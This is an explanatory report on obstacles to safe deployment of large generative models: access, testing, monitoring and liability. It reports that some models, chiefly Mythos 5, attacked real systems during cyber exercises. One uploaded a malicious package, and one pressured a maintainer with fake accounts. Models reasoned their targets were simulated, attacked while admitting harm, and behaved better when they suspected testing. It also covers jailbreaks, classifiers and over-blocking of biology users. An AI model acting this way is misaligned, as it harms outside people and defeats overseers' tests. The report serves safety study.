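# Obstacles to deploying large generative models safely: access, monitoring and liability

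## What is released, who handles it, and why its effects are hard to foresee

A large generative model is an artificial intelligence (AI) model that is trained on very broad data, produces text, code, images or actions, and can perform tasks its makers did not choose. OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, was an early example that businesses could pay to use. Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini are current examples. Companies use these models to answer customers, write software and summarise records, and some people use them for fraud and harassment. Deploying a model safely means estimating what it can do, deciding who gets access, monitoring how people use it, responding to harm and settling who pays for that harm.

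The average performance of large generative models improves predictably as developers make them larger, but nobody can list in advance everything a particular model can do or everything people will do with it. This causes much of the difficulty in deploying them safely.

### From developer to user

A model's developer is the organisation that trains it. In the first and most expensive stage, pre-training, the developer runs billions or trillions of examples through a neural network, a mesh of simple calculating units joined by connections of varying strength. When the network's output is wrong, an algorithm adjusts the connections. Their strengths are stored as numbers called weights, and anyone with a copy of the weights can run and alter the model. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) estimate in the second *International AI Safety Report* that pre-training a leading model takes weeks or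 months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The developer then refines the weights on narrower material, for instance by rewarding answers that human raters prefer. Further training on a chosen set of examples is called fine-tuning, and customers can sometimes do it too.

Most customers send requests through an application programming interface (API) and receive answers the same way. The model stays on the provider's computers, so these customers never have access to its weights. Some developers instead publish the weights for anyone to download, and nobody can recall such an open-weight model after its release.

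People usually use a generative model as part of a larger system. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat window, web access and other software, which may include a filter for harmful requests. Such a filter is separate from the model's weights, so someone who has only the weights does not have the filter.

Anthropic trains Claude and releases it by the usual commercial route. Sacra, a company research firm, lists Anthropic's own API, Amazon Bedrock, Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry as the ways software builders can get access. Customers can then embed Claude in their own products, connect it to their business data and define tools for it to use. Suppose a software company buys access through Bedrock, builds an assistant that drafts letters about insurance claims, and sells it to an insurer. Anthropic chose the training, and Amazon holds the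 software company's account. The software company wrote the standing instructions and decided which records the model could reach, and a clerk at the insurer types the request. The software company and the insurer are both deployers, meaning organisations that build a model into a product or use it in their own work. For Anthropic, all of this is downstream use, meaning use in a setting the developer does not run. If a letter wrongly tells a widow that she has no claim, the cause may lie with any of these parties or in how their choices combined.

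Real chains can be longer. In *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026) add suppliers of data and computing power, firms that fine-tune models for a particular trade, and integrators who fit them into larger software. They contrast these chains with those of older single-task systems, such as credit scoring, where developer and customer often worked together and both knew what the system was for. The maker of a general model may never learn its final use. After another firm has fine-tuned the model, nobody can cleanly separate the original part from the added part.

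Anthropic and OpenAI differ in their accounting on who supplies a model sold through a cloud partner. According to Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*, Anthropic regards itself as the primary provider and the cloud as a distribution channel, so it books the full amount the customer spends. OpenAI treats Microsoft as the primary provider for sales through Microsoft's cloud and books only its own share, about 20 cents on the dollar. US accounting rules permit both methods, and neither determines who is liable for harm.

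### Predictable on average, unpredictable in particular

Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022) stated the problem early and clearly in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*. They all worked at Anthropic, so they were describing their own industry. They acknowledged that other researchers had already made the individual points and presented the overall account as their contribution. They argued that predictability drives companies to build and release these models quickly, while unpredictability makes the consequences hard to anticipate. They broke this thesis down into four features.

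A model's general performance improves smoothly as developers increase its size, its training data and the computing power in the right proportions. Researchers measure this performance by the loss, a score for how badly the model predicts data such as the next word in a text. The loss falls along a power law, so each tenfold increase in scale cuts it by about the same fraction. If size, data or computing power lags behind the others, it limits the gain. Lower loss tends to go with better results on many tasks, though only on average.

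Specific abilities can nonetheless arrive abruptly. Versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters (roughly, weights) added three-digit numbers correctly less than 1% of the time, while the version with 175 billion did so 80% of the time. Performance on one task can jump while average performance changes smoothly, because any single task is a tiny part of everything the model produces. Ganguli and colleagues reported an impression, not a measurement, that such jumps affect a minority of tasks but are not especially rare.

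The other two features are open-ended inputs and open-ended outputs. A model accepts input on any subject, so an ability can go unnoticed until someone happens to type a request that reveals it. In one experiment, researchers had language models predict whether criminal defendants would reoffend, a use the researchers themselves opposed. The same request may also produce a useful, irrelevant, false or abusive reply, and it is hard to predict which.

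For deployment, open-ended input is probably the hardest of these problems to solve. Better forecasting might one day make sudden jumps in ability predictable, but it would not reveal what millions of users will ask for or what a deployer will connect the model to.

### The case of AI Dungeon

Ganguli and colleagues illustrated the point with AI Dungeon, a fantasy game that Latitude, a Utah startup, launched in December 2019. It used an earlier OpenAI model whose weights were public. Players typed what their character did or said, and the model wrote what happened next. Utah Business counted 100,000 players in the first week and more than a million six weeks later. In July 2020 Latitude introduced a version based on GPT-3, which it had fine-tuned on the game's data (*AI Dungeon: Dragon Model Upgrade*, 2020). This version cost players $10 a month, Publishers Weekly (2020) reported.

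At that time OpenAI was giving direct access to GPT-3 only to selected customers. Players soon found that with the right opening text they could steer the game to any topic, and some used it to try out GPT-3. Latitude had expected this. Its cofounder Nick Walton, posting as nickwalton00 (2020), explained that the older GPT-2 model produced the first reply to a custom opening "to prevent backdoor access to the OpenAI API". GPT-3 took over from the next turn, so players could still reach it after one reply.

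Ganguli and colleagues concluded that the game carried the full range of GPT-3's capabilities. Walton was more guarded in the thread they cite, considering the game a poor test of GPT-3 in general because of its fine-tuning, its settings and its short memory of about 1,000 tokens (word fragments). The output was not always as good as what OpenAI's direct customers got, but players could reach any subject, and that range mattered more for safety.

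Wired's *It Began as an AI-Fueled Dungeon Game. It Got Much Darker* (2021) recounts the consequences, which became public the following spring. OpenAI required most customers to use its filters for profanity, hate speech and sexual content, but it had exempted Latitude. About nine months after the upgrade, a new OpenAI monitoring system detected some players prompting the game to write sexual stories involving children. OpenAI demanded immediate action, and Latitude switched on a moderation system. Players said it gave warnings over harmless phrases like "8-year-old laptop", an error known as a false positive. Players also objected to staff reading private stories, and the game's rating on Google's app store fell from as high as 4.8 to 2.6, according to Utah Business. OpenAI then made Latitude use its filters.

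OpenAI had anticipated the general category of problem, since it had a filter for sexual content. Within months of the launch, players had noticed that the game sometimes wrote children into sexual scenes and had posted about it online. Latitude had already banned some users. The failure was due partly to a lack of foresight and partly to poor communication from players to Latitude and from Latitude to OpenAI.

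### Why developers release anyway

Ganguli and colleagues gave three reasons why companies would go on releasing models they did not fully understand. The simplest was financial, because when a developer can calculate what a larger model will cost and roughly how much better it will be, training it looks more like an ordinary investment than speculative research. The second was scientific, since researchers need large models to study how they behave and to test new methods. The third was the prestige of having a frontier model, which helps with recruiting, selling other services and national pride. About a year after GPT-3, companies in China, Israel, South Korea, Britain and the United States announced models of a similar scale in quick succession.

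Fear of rivals is not a separate item on that list, but today it would need to be. Bengio and colleagues describe how a company that delays a release for more testing risks losing customers to a less cautious competitor. Anthropic has since filed to sell shares to the public. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), a writer on AI, interprets the prospectus to mean that the company will not slow down on its own and expects to lose to rivals unless its models help build their successors. Anthropic also tells investors in the filing that the technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. The filing thus discloses, as a business risk, the tension that Anthropic's researchers described in 2022.

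The 2022 paper lists three barriers that counter these motives: the need for money and engineers, unsolved safety problems, and the lack of any shared standard for safe deployment. These barriers have since changed in different ways.

Training a leading model from scratch has become much more expensive. GPT-3 cost an estimated several million dollars to train. Bengio and colleagues put the cost of a leading system at hundreds of millions, and say training costs have grown about 3.5 times a year since 2020, or roughly 150-fold in four years. Mowshowitz counts about $800 billion in commitments by Anthropic for computing power. These costs limit who can lead more than who can have a capable model, because followers can copy a model's abilities for far less through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. Some researchers have used distillation to fine-tune highly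 capable models with as few as 1,000 examples.

Standards have changed the most since 2022, when there were none for safe deployment. By the end of 2025, the European Union had a code of practice for general-purpose AI, China had the second version of a safety governance framework, and the G7 countries had a common format for companies to report on their risk management. Twelve companies also published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, describing what they would do as their models became more capable. Most of these measures were voluntary, the company frameworks covered different risks, and there was little evidence of how well any of the measures worked in practice.

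Safeguards have become harder to bypass, but users can still sometimes get harmful output by rewording a request or splitting it into smaller steps. Developers cannot always predict what behaviour training will produce. Testing before release has also got worse in one respect, because models now more often distinguish a test from real use.

### What this does to access, monitoring and liability

A developer has to set its access rules before it knows how its model will be misused. OpenAI first opened GPT-3 to a small group and relied on structured access, which lets people use a model through a controlled interface without receiving its weights. It also capped the length of GPT-3's output, because earlier propaganda campaigns had used long misleading articles written by people. A pilot study later showed that the cap had little effect on violations of OpenAI's rules. OpenAI's *Lessons learned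 on language model safety and misuse* (2022) reports that the company came to think short posts that boost misleading content were the greater risk. OpenAI could correct its mistake because the model still ran on its own service, whereas it could not have enforced or adjusted a cap if it had published the weights.

Monitoring has a similar weakness. A developer may use a safety classifier, a separate and smaller AI system that flags or blocks dangerous requests and outputs, but somebody must first decide what counts as dangerous. OpenAI built its early detection around the misuse it expected, such as misleading political content and malware. It later stopped hundreds of actors who were misusing GPT-3 for a much wider range of purposes, including spam for dubious medical products and role-play of racist fantasies. Insurance Journal's *From Dating Scams to Fake Lawyers* (2026) summarised a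 later OpenAI report on banned accounts whose users had posed as a dating agency, as law firms and as US officials. The same report included a smear campaign against Japan's prime minister, so OpenAI had been right to worry about political influence, but a team that monitored only for the misuse it expected would have missed the other cases.

The law usually limits liability to foreseeable harm, roughly what a reasonable party should have anticipated. Wang and colleagues point out that this favours the makers of general-purpose products. Nobody holds a telephone manufacturer liable for a crime planned by phone. A model developer can make the same argument about uses it never chose, and can add that a deployer later changed the model. Wang and colleagues do not think this should excuse developers, who keep control over the systems they release and on whom everyone further down the chain depends.

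A developer will also find it harder to argue that it never considered harm if it has publicly warned investors that its technology could be catastrophic. But such a broad warning doesn't cover any particular victim or use, so an injured person may still have to show that the developer should have expected something closer to what happened. In the AI Dungeon case, players noticed the problem first, Latitude learned of it next, and OpenAI, which had the power to cut off access, says it found out last.

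## Estimating capabilities and rare failures before release

Before releasing a model, a developer can forecast its abilities from those of smaller models and then test the finished one. Testing can prove that a model does something dangerous, but finding no danger is much weaker evidence that the model is safe, because users will soon send it far more requests than any tester could.

### What a scaling law predicts

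The smooth improvement of large models follows a formula called a scaling law, which Kaplan and colleagues (2020) measured in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. In its simplest version, for a model with N parameters and ample training data and computing power, the loss L is

L(N) = (N₀ / N)^α

where N₀ and α are constants that researchers fit to their measurements. Kaplan and colleagues put α at about 0.076. Ten times as many parameters therefore multiply the loss by 10^−0.076, or about 0.84, which is a cut of 16%. The next tenfold increase cuts the remaining loss by another 16%. Data and computing power follow similar formulas with their own constants. On a graph with logarithmic axes the relation is a straight line, so a developer can train several cheap models, draw the line through their results and read off the loss of a much more expensive one.

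A language model's prediction error must eventually level off, because some of what people write is unpredictable even to a perfect model. Ganguli and colleagues point out that this minimum error is hard to estimate in advance, and that important abilities may still appear before models reach it.

The formula predicts the loss on text similar to the training data, but not which tasks the model will be able to do at that loss or whether its output will be harmless. In one of Ganguli and colleagues' experiments, larger models had lower loss but wrote more toxic text, meaning rude, disrespectful or unreasonable language. The toxicity rose smoothly with model size.

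### Sudden abilities and how researchers score them

GPT-3's accuracy on three-digit addition rose with model size from under 1% to 8% at 13 billion parameters, and then to 80% in the largest version. Ganguli and colleagues give two other examples. On a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, DeepMind's Gopher scored below 30% at every size under 6 billion parameters, little better than the 25% expected from guessing, but 60% at 280 billion. A family of Google models improved very little on a set of programming problems over a hundredfold increase in size, then went from solving 6% of them at 68 billion parameters to 13% at 138 billion.

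Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many such jumps come from how researchers score the task. The addition score gave credit only if every digit was right. If a model gets each digit of a three-digit answer right independently with probability p, it gets the whole answer right with probability p³. As p rises from 20% to 43% to 93%, the score rises from 0.8% to 8% to 80%, which is roughly GPT-3's record. These values of p are invented for illustration, but when Schaeffer and colleagues rescored GPT-3's actual arithmetic answers with partial credit for nearly correct ones, most of the abruptness disappeared. In a large public collection of tasks, more than 92% of the claimed jumps appeared under just two scoring rules, neither of which gives partial credit.

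Forecasters can see an ability coming by tracking a finer-grained score in small models. But many of the abilities that matter for safety are all-or-nothing in practice. A payment with two of its three digits right is still wrong, and an attack program that almost works does no damage. Anyone deploying the model may therefore still see a usable ability appear suddenly, even when the underlying skill has grown steadily.

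A finer score also doesn't help with an ability that nobody thinks to measure, as Ganguli and colleagues showed with an experiment on reoffending. They used records of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, to describe defendants to language models in short prompts, and asked whether each would reoffend. The largest model, with 52 billion parameters, was right 63% of the time, compared with 66% for COMPAS, a commercial risk score that American courts had used. When the prompt mentioned race, the model's rate of wrongly predicting that a defendant would reoffend was 2.21 times as high for Black defendants as for white ones. The ratio was 1.92 for COMPAS, and 1.5 for the model when the prompt left race out. Nobody had trained the model for this task, and accuracy had risen gradually as models got larger.

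More recent work has mostly improved forecasts of broad trends. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) timed skilled people on a set of mainly software tasks and then gave the tasks to successive models. The tasks that the best models could complete with a 50% success rate had doubled in length about every seven months since 2019. A developer can use this trend to guess roughly when models will manage a week's work, but not to tell whether its next model will be able to break into a particular kind of network. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) say methods for anticipating misuse are still immature, because what a leading model can do depends on the prompt, the tools attached to it and the product around it. They add that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people might misuse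 their systems.

### A test shows only what the testers drew out

Elicitation means getting a model to show what it can do. Testers can write better prompts, include worked examples, connect tools, allow more time for reasoning or fine-tune the model on similar tasks. Each of these may turn a failure into a success. Tests can therefore prove that a model has an ability, but not that it lacks one. Users will keep trying for months after release and may succeed where the testers failed.

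A model that refuses a harmful request once may still answer it if asked repeatedly. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five small open-weight models, which their developers had trained to refuse harmful requests, on 313 such requests without jailbreaks. When Llama-3.1-8B answered each request once, taking its likeliest next word at each step, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of them. When it answered each request 10,000 times and could vary its wording, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. For Olmo-3-7B, the most resistant of the five, that share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

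An automated judge scored these answers, and there were so many that even rare mistakes could affect the results. If the judge wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, those errors alone would mark about 63% of the requests as having produced a harmful answer. The low figure for Olmo suggests that the judge's error rate was considerably lower, so most of the rise for Llama is probably real. The ranking of the models also changed with the number of tries. Llama-3.1-8B looked safer than Qwen2.5-7B at first but less safe after about 1,000 answers per request.

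Testers looking for the limits of a model's ability often remove its safeguards. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, describes doing this in its *Incident Report*. For cybersecurity tests, it gave models open internet access, as a human attacker would have, and as a trusted partner it could switch off the developers' safety classifiers. Testing this way gives AISI more information about what a model could do if misused, but gives deployers less information about the commercial product, which has its filters on.

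A test can underestimate misbehaviour if its runs end early. In a later AISI experiment, Anthropic's Opus 4.8 reasoned at such length that it ran out of working memory before the planned end of the test in 153 of 200 runs. AISI's researchers warn that their figure for its misbehaviour may therefore be too low. Anyone who relies on a test report needs to know how many attempts the testers made, which tools they gave the model, whether the filters were on and what ended each run.

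### No failures in 10,000 tests

Suppose a developer sends a model 10,000 test requests and sees no failures. If the tests are independent and the true failure rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^10,000, which is 5% when p is about 0.0003, or 3 in 10,000. At any higher failure rate, the developer would have seen at least one failure more than 95% of the time. Statisticians call 3 in 10,000 the 95% upper bound on the failure rate. When no test fails, this bound is about 3 divided by the number of tests.

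A popular model may receive 100 million requests a day. At 3 failures per 10,000 requests, it would fail 30,000 times a day. The true number may be far lower or even zero, but the tests cannot rule out 30,000. To lower the bound to one failure a day, the developer would need 300 million tests without a failure, as many requests as users send in three days.

The calculation depends on assumptions that real tests often break:

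- The tests must be independent. If the 10,000 requests are 100 questions, each rephrased 100 times, and the rephrasings all behave alike, the developer really has 100 tests. The bound is then about 3%, or 3 million failures a day.
- The test requests must resemble real ones. A set written by the developer's staff will under-represent whatever they didn't think of, and people who are trying to cause failures do not pick their requests at random.
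- Someone must recognise every failure. If the grader catches only half of them, the bound doubles to 60,000 a day.
- The model and everything around it must stay the same. A new system prompt, a new tool or a round of fine-tuning makes the old result unreliable.

A developer may accept a bound of this size for minor errors, but it is useless when the failure is helping someone build a biological weapon, because one such failure could be too many.

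### Forecasting from hundreds of requests to tens of thousands

The upper bound counts each test only as a pass or a fail, which leaves out near misses. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) found a way to use them. A request that the model refuses once may still have a small chance of succeeding on another try, because the model picks its words partly at random. The researchers call this chance the request's elicitation probability. Two requests that both failed may have probabilities of one in a million and one in a hundred, and much of the danger at deployment comes from the few requests with the highest probabilities.

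Jones and colleagues observe that these highest probabilities grow in a regular way as the number of requests increases. They convert each probability p into a score, −log(−log p), and plot the scores against the logarithm of the number of requests. For the riskiest requests, the points lie close to a straight line. Extreme value theory, which engineers use to estimate the worst flood in a century, gives a reason to expect this pattern in many kinds of data. The researchers fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test set and extend it.

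In an invented example, the riskiest request in a typical hundred has a 10^−6 chance of producing a harmful answer, and the riskiest in a thousand has a 10^−4 chance. The tenfold increase in requests shrinks the size of the exponent by a third, from 6 to 4, and the straight line means that each further tenfold increase also shrinks it by a third. The riskiest of 10,000 requests would then have about a 0.2% chance of producing a harmful answer (an exponent of about 2.7), and the riskiest of 100,000 about a 1.7% chance (an exponent of about 1.8). A developer who tested 1,000 requests once each would almost certainly have seen no harmful answer.

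The researchers can use the same line to estimate how many requests exceed a chosen danger level. They can also estimate the chance that at least one of n requests produces a harmful answer, which is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ), where pᵢ is the chance for request i. Even if each of 100,000 requests has only a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance that at least one does is about 63%.

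To check the method, Jones and colleagues had a version of Claude without refusal training write 100,000 requests for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They made forecasts from test sets of 100 to 1,000 requests and compared them with the results from sets of 10,000 to 90,000. When they forecast from 900 requests to 90,000, 86% of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. For the single riskiest request, 72% of forecasts across all the sizes they tried were that close, but the average error was a factor of about 50, so some of the others must have been very far off. The method's forecasts were too low, which makes a model look safer than it is, 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical model.

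A forecast that is accurate to within a factor of ten is good enough to decide which weakness to fix first, but not to certify that a model is safe. The forecast rests on only ten data points and assumes that real requests come from the same source as the test requests. Jones and colleagues did not study attackers who adapt, as real attackers do when they learn from each refusal. Their largest sets held 90,000 requests, about a thousandth of the day's traffic in the example above.

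The method needs good estimates of very small probabilities, and the direct way to get one is to ask the same question tens of thousands of times. For most of their tests, Jones and colleagues used a shortcut, computing how likely the model was to write one particular harmful sentence. Angell and colleagues use a more general method, adjusting the model's internal activity as it runs to create an unsafe version that often gives harmful answers. They weight each harmful answer from this version by how much less likely the original model was to write it, so an answer the original was 5,000 times less likely to write counts as 1/5,000. The average over all the answers estimates the original model's failure rate. With 500 answers they could estimate a rate of around 1 in 10,000, and they generally needed 10 to 20 times fewer answers than direct counting requires.

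They also found that an innocent rewording of a request could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude, so a precise figure for one wording is little help in estimating the probability for another. The method requires changing the model's internals, so outside testers with only API access can't use it.

### When tests reached real systems

All these calculations assume that a model behaves in use as it does in tests. A series of accidents in 2026 tested that assumption. Models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta attacked real computer systems, several of them during cybersecurity exercises that were supposed to stay inside a practice network.

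Anthropic assessed four such incidents in September 2026. Each model was doing a capture-the-flag exercise, in which it must break into a practice machine and find a hidden piece of data. The instructions said there was no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to the public library from which most Python software is installed. Anthropic had seen no warning of misbehaviour this serious in its audits before release. Those audits had never included an exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no solution within the permitted area.

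AISI's incident differed in that AISI had connected the models to the internet on purpose. In July 2026 it ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with seven models, and in 10 of the runs a model acted against real people or organisations. Nine of those 10 were among the 43 runs that used Mythos 5, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst run, the model submitted malicious code to an open-source project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm. In some runs a faulty prompt had led the model to conclude that the task had no legitimate solution, but it also misbehaved in runs where it had what it needed.

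Mythos 5's written reasoning often described its targets as simulated. Anthropic at first took these statements at face value and described its own incidents as closer to operational failures, but later withdrew that interpretation. When its researchers showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the same evidence piece by piece, without the preceding work, the copies were much more likely to identify the system as real. The model seems to have interpreted the evidence in whatever way let it continue working.

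Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the AISI incident in October with simulated tools, so that nothing could reach the real internet. They stopped the run just before the attack and edited the model's summary of its earlier work, adding up to 16 statements that the maintainer was a real person, unconnected with the exercise. They then either let the model continue or asked it about the situation. With about four statements added, Mythos 5 said more often than not that an attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds. When left to continue, it attacked in every run, even with all 16 statements. Adding a further section that told it not to attack stopped it in 22 of 25 runs. Most of the other models also attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would cause harm, but they did so less consistently.

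This is a serious problem for common safety tests in which testers describe a situation and ask the model what would be right. Mythos 5 could have passed such a test and still carried out the attack. To learn how a model behaves on tasks that take hours, testers have to run it on such tasks.

### Models that notice the test

Järviniemi and colleagues also ran eight models several times through each of 100 similar simulated scenarios. They counted how often a model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise, and how often it correctly stated in its reasoning that its tool results were fabricated. The Mythos and Opus models are Anthropic's, and the GPT models are OpenAI's.

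| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code | Stated that tool results were fabricated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | under 10% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | 89% |
| Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | under 10% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | 24% |
| Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | under 10% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | under 10% |
| Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | under 10% |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | under 10% |

A model that believes it is in a simulation may attack because it expects no one to be hurt, in which case the test overstates the danger. GPT-6 Astra's 32% is therefore hard to interpret, though its attacks still broke the rules of the exercise.

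A test can also understate the danger if a model behaves well because it guesses that its behavior is being tested. Mythos 5 mentioned this possibility in only 2% of runs, but it identified the purpose as testing its behavior 45% of the time when the researchers asked afterwards. Anthropic's newer models, which attacked rarely or never, mentioned the possibility much more often. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't tell how much of the improvement comes from better training and how much from models getting better at guessing that they are being tested.

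No attacks in 300 runs gives an upper bound of about 1% on the attack rate, and the true bound is higher because the runs repeat the same 100 scenarios. GPT-5.5's zero is also weak evidence because, when it didn't attack, its reasoning mostly cited practical obstacles, such as expecting the attack to fail, and seldom cited harm or the rules. A more capable model would face fewer obstacles, and the attack rate rose to 7% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 32% for GPT-6 Astra.

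Results also vary between test designs. Anthropic built its own simulated version of the exercises and found that Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in roughly 30% of runs, while AISI found rates of 1% and 0.3% for the same models. The two teams used different scenarios and counted different things, so both sets of figures could be right. But a developer that had run only one of these tests would have formed a very different view of its model depending on which one it ran. Anthropic describes building tests that represent how a model will behave in use as an open research problem.

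Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that testers treat bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model describes its surroundings as simulated. The incidents support this advice, since Mythos 5 described its surroundings that way while on the real internet. Such statements also appear occasionally in ordinary work, and OpenAI found them in 0.76% of its internal traffic. Good behaviour deserves less trust when the model has recognised the test, because it may behave worse when it detects no monitoring.

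### Who gets to test

Test results depend heavily on how the test is designed, so a second team with different methods can find what the first one missed. An outside team also has less reason to hope for a good result than a company that has already paid to train the model.

What an outside tester can find depends on its access. An ordinary customer can send requests and read the answers, with the filters on. AISI could switch the filters off and read the models' full reasoning, and Järviniemi and colleagues say they could not have understood the incident without that reasoning. They still lacked details of how the developers had trained the models, so they could only suggest a cause. They suggest that training that rewards finishing tasks may favour models that reason their way past objections. Anthropic has since given METR, an independent testing organisation, wider access to investigate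 its four incidents, including other transcripts and permission for staff to share confidential information.

Developers can stop granting such access where it is voluntary. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to approved partners on 1 September 2026, four weeks after AISI published its account of the July incident. Kelly (2026) relays a Financial Times report in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* that Anthropic had, for the first time, declined to submit a model to AISI before release, while giving access to similar American organisations. The decision prompted fears of protectionism among US developers. The US government had temporarily restricted exports of Mythos 5 in June. Later in September, Kelly (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that AISI would not get to test new models from either company, the second such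 case in a month for Anthropic.

AISI later gained access to Mythos 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra and included both among the eight models in its October experiments. By then, approved partners had been using Mythos 5.1 for weeks, so AISI's findings could no longer affect the decision to release it.

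## Deciding who may use the model, and in what form

After testing a model, a developer can keep it for its own staff, share it with a few partners, open it to applicants who pass a check, sell it to the public through a filtered API, or publish its weights. Each successive option lets more people use the model and gives the developer less control over how they use it.

### Five forms of release

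In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2 but published only its smallest version. In what it called a staged release, it published larger versions over the next nine months, ending with the full model of 1.5 billion parameters, and shared some versions privately with research partners. OpenAI said this would give people "time to assess the properties of these models", as Louise Marie Hurel recalls in *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary for the British defence think tank RUSI. Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director at the time, expected that the technology could be good enough for propaganda within a year or two. OpenAI could delay each larger version, but it could not recall a version once people had downloaded it.

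Toby Shevlane's *Structured Access* (2022) argued for a different approach, which OpenAI had already used for GPT-3. A developer that keeps the weights can restrict what people do with the model and stop them from altering or copying it. Irene Solaiman's *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) set out six levels of access: fully closed, staged release, hosted access, API access, downloadable and fully open. The table simplifies that scale and divides API access by who can get it.

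| Form of release | What the developer can observe | What it can change | What it can withdraw | Who is shut out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use only | All use that it logs | Everything | Everything | Everyone outside, including testers it has not invited |
| A few named partners | Use that it logs, plus what partners report | The model, its safeguards and the terms | Any partner's access | Everyone the developer did not pick |
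| Vetted users | Use that it logs, linked to a verified identity | The same, separately for each level of access | Any user's access | People who cannot prove what they do |
| Public API with safeguards | Use that it logs, often by people it knows little about | The model and its filters, for everyone at once | Any account, or the whole service | People whose legitimate work the filters block |
| Open weights | Almost nothing | Only later versions | Nothing that people have already downloaded | People without the computers or skill to run it |

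Closing an account does not recover an attack program that the user has already saved. Some business API customers are also much harder to monitor because they have zero data retention contracts, under which the provider does not store their requests and outputs. When a company uses its own model internally, nobody outside can check what it says about the model.

### Selected partners: Project Glasswing

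In April 2026 Anthropic had a model, Claude Mythos Preview, that could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. It had found thousands of serious flaws, including a 27-year-old one in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Finding flaws is a dual-use ability, meaning it has both legitimate and harmful uses. Anthropic decided against a public release and set up a programme for defenders, which it described in *Project Glasswing* (2026).

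The 11 outside launch partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. It wanted these organisations to repair their software before attackers had a similar model.

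On June 2 Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, many of them in power, water and healthcare. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic estimated that a major attack on most of its partners could affect more than 100 million people. It expected many other developers to have similar models within six to twelve months, so the defenders' head start would end between December 2026 and June 2027. But OpenAI, its main rival, announced a similar model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, only one week after Mythos Preview and shared it with hundreds of organisations, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic releases 'safe' version of its Mythos AI technology* (2026). OpenAI planned to add thousands more within weeks.

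In October, Anthropic merged the Glasswing programme into a wider system of applications and moved its members to the highest of three access levels.

### One model with two sets of safeguards

On June 9, nine weeks after announcing Glasswing, Anthropic released the same class of model to the public as Claude Fable 5. It also launched Claude Mythos 5, which is the same underlying model, that day. In Fable 5, safety classifiers check for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts at distillation. When they detect one, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead and the user is notified. Mythos 5 went to Glasswing partners without the cybersecurity classifiers.

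This arrangement lets a developer sell most of a model's abilities widely while reserving the most dangerous ones for people it has vetted. It also makes the classifiers the main barrier between the public and those abilities. Outside testers had found no universal jailbreak, a method of prompting that opens a whole class of harmful uses, although AISI had made progress towards one in a short trial. In *New Anthropic Fable 5 Is a "Mythos-Class" LLM Available to All* (Poireault, 2026), Andrew Rubin, who runs the security company Illumio, said that attackers would "go straight after the capability itself".

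Anthropic reported that the older model took over in fewer than 5% of sessions, but the share can be much higher for some professions. If 3% of all sessions concern biology or chemistry and the classifiers redirect every one of them, the average can stay below 5% even though a biologist never gets an answer from Fable 5 about biology. Anthropic had in fact set the classifiers to redirect most requests in those two fields. pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* reported that AI researchers objected within days.

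Anthropic replied that waiting for better biology safeguards would have delayed the release by weeks or months. It later rewrote the classifier's rules to allow more harmless uses. The earlier release gave programmers a stronger model sooner, but it was a worse trade for biologists, who paid for Fable 5 and mostly got Opus 4.8.

Anthropic still uses the pairing, though a government order led it to take both models offline temporarily in June. It announced the current versions on November 9 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Anyone can use Fable 5.2, and organisations working in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos 5.2.

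### Vetting people who apply

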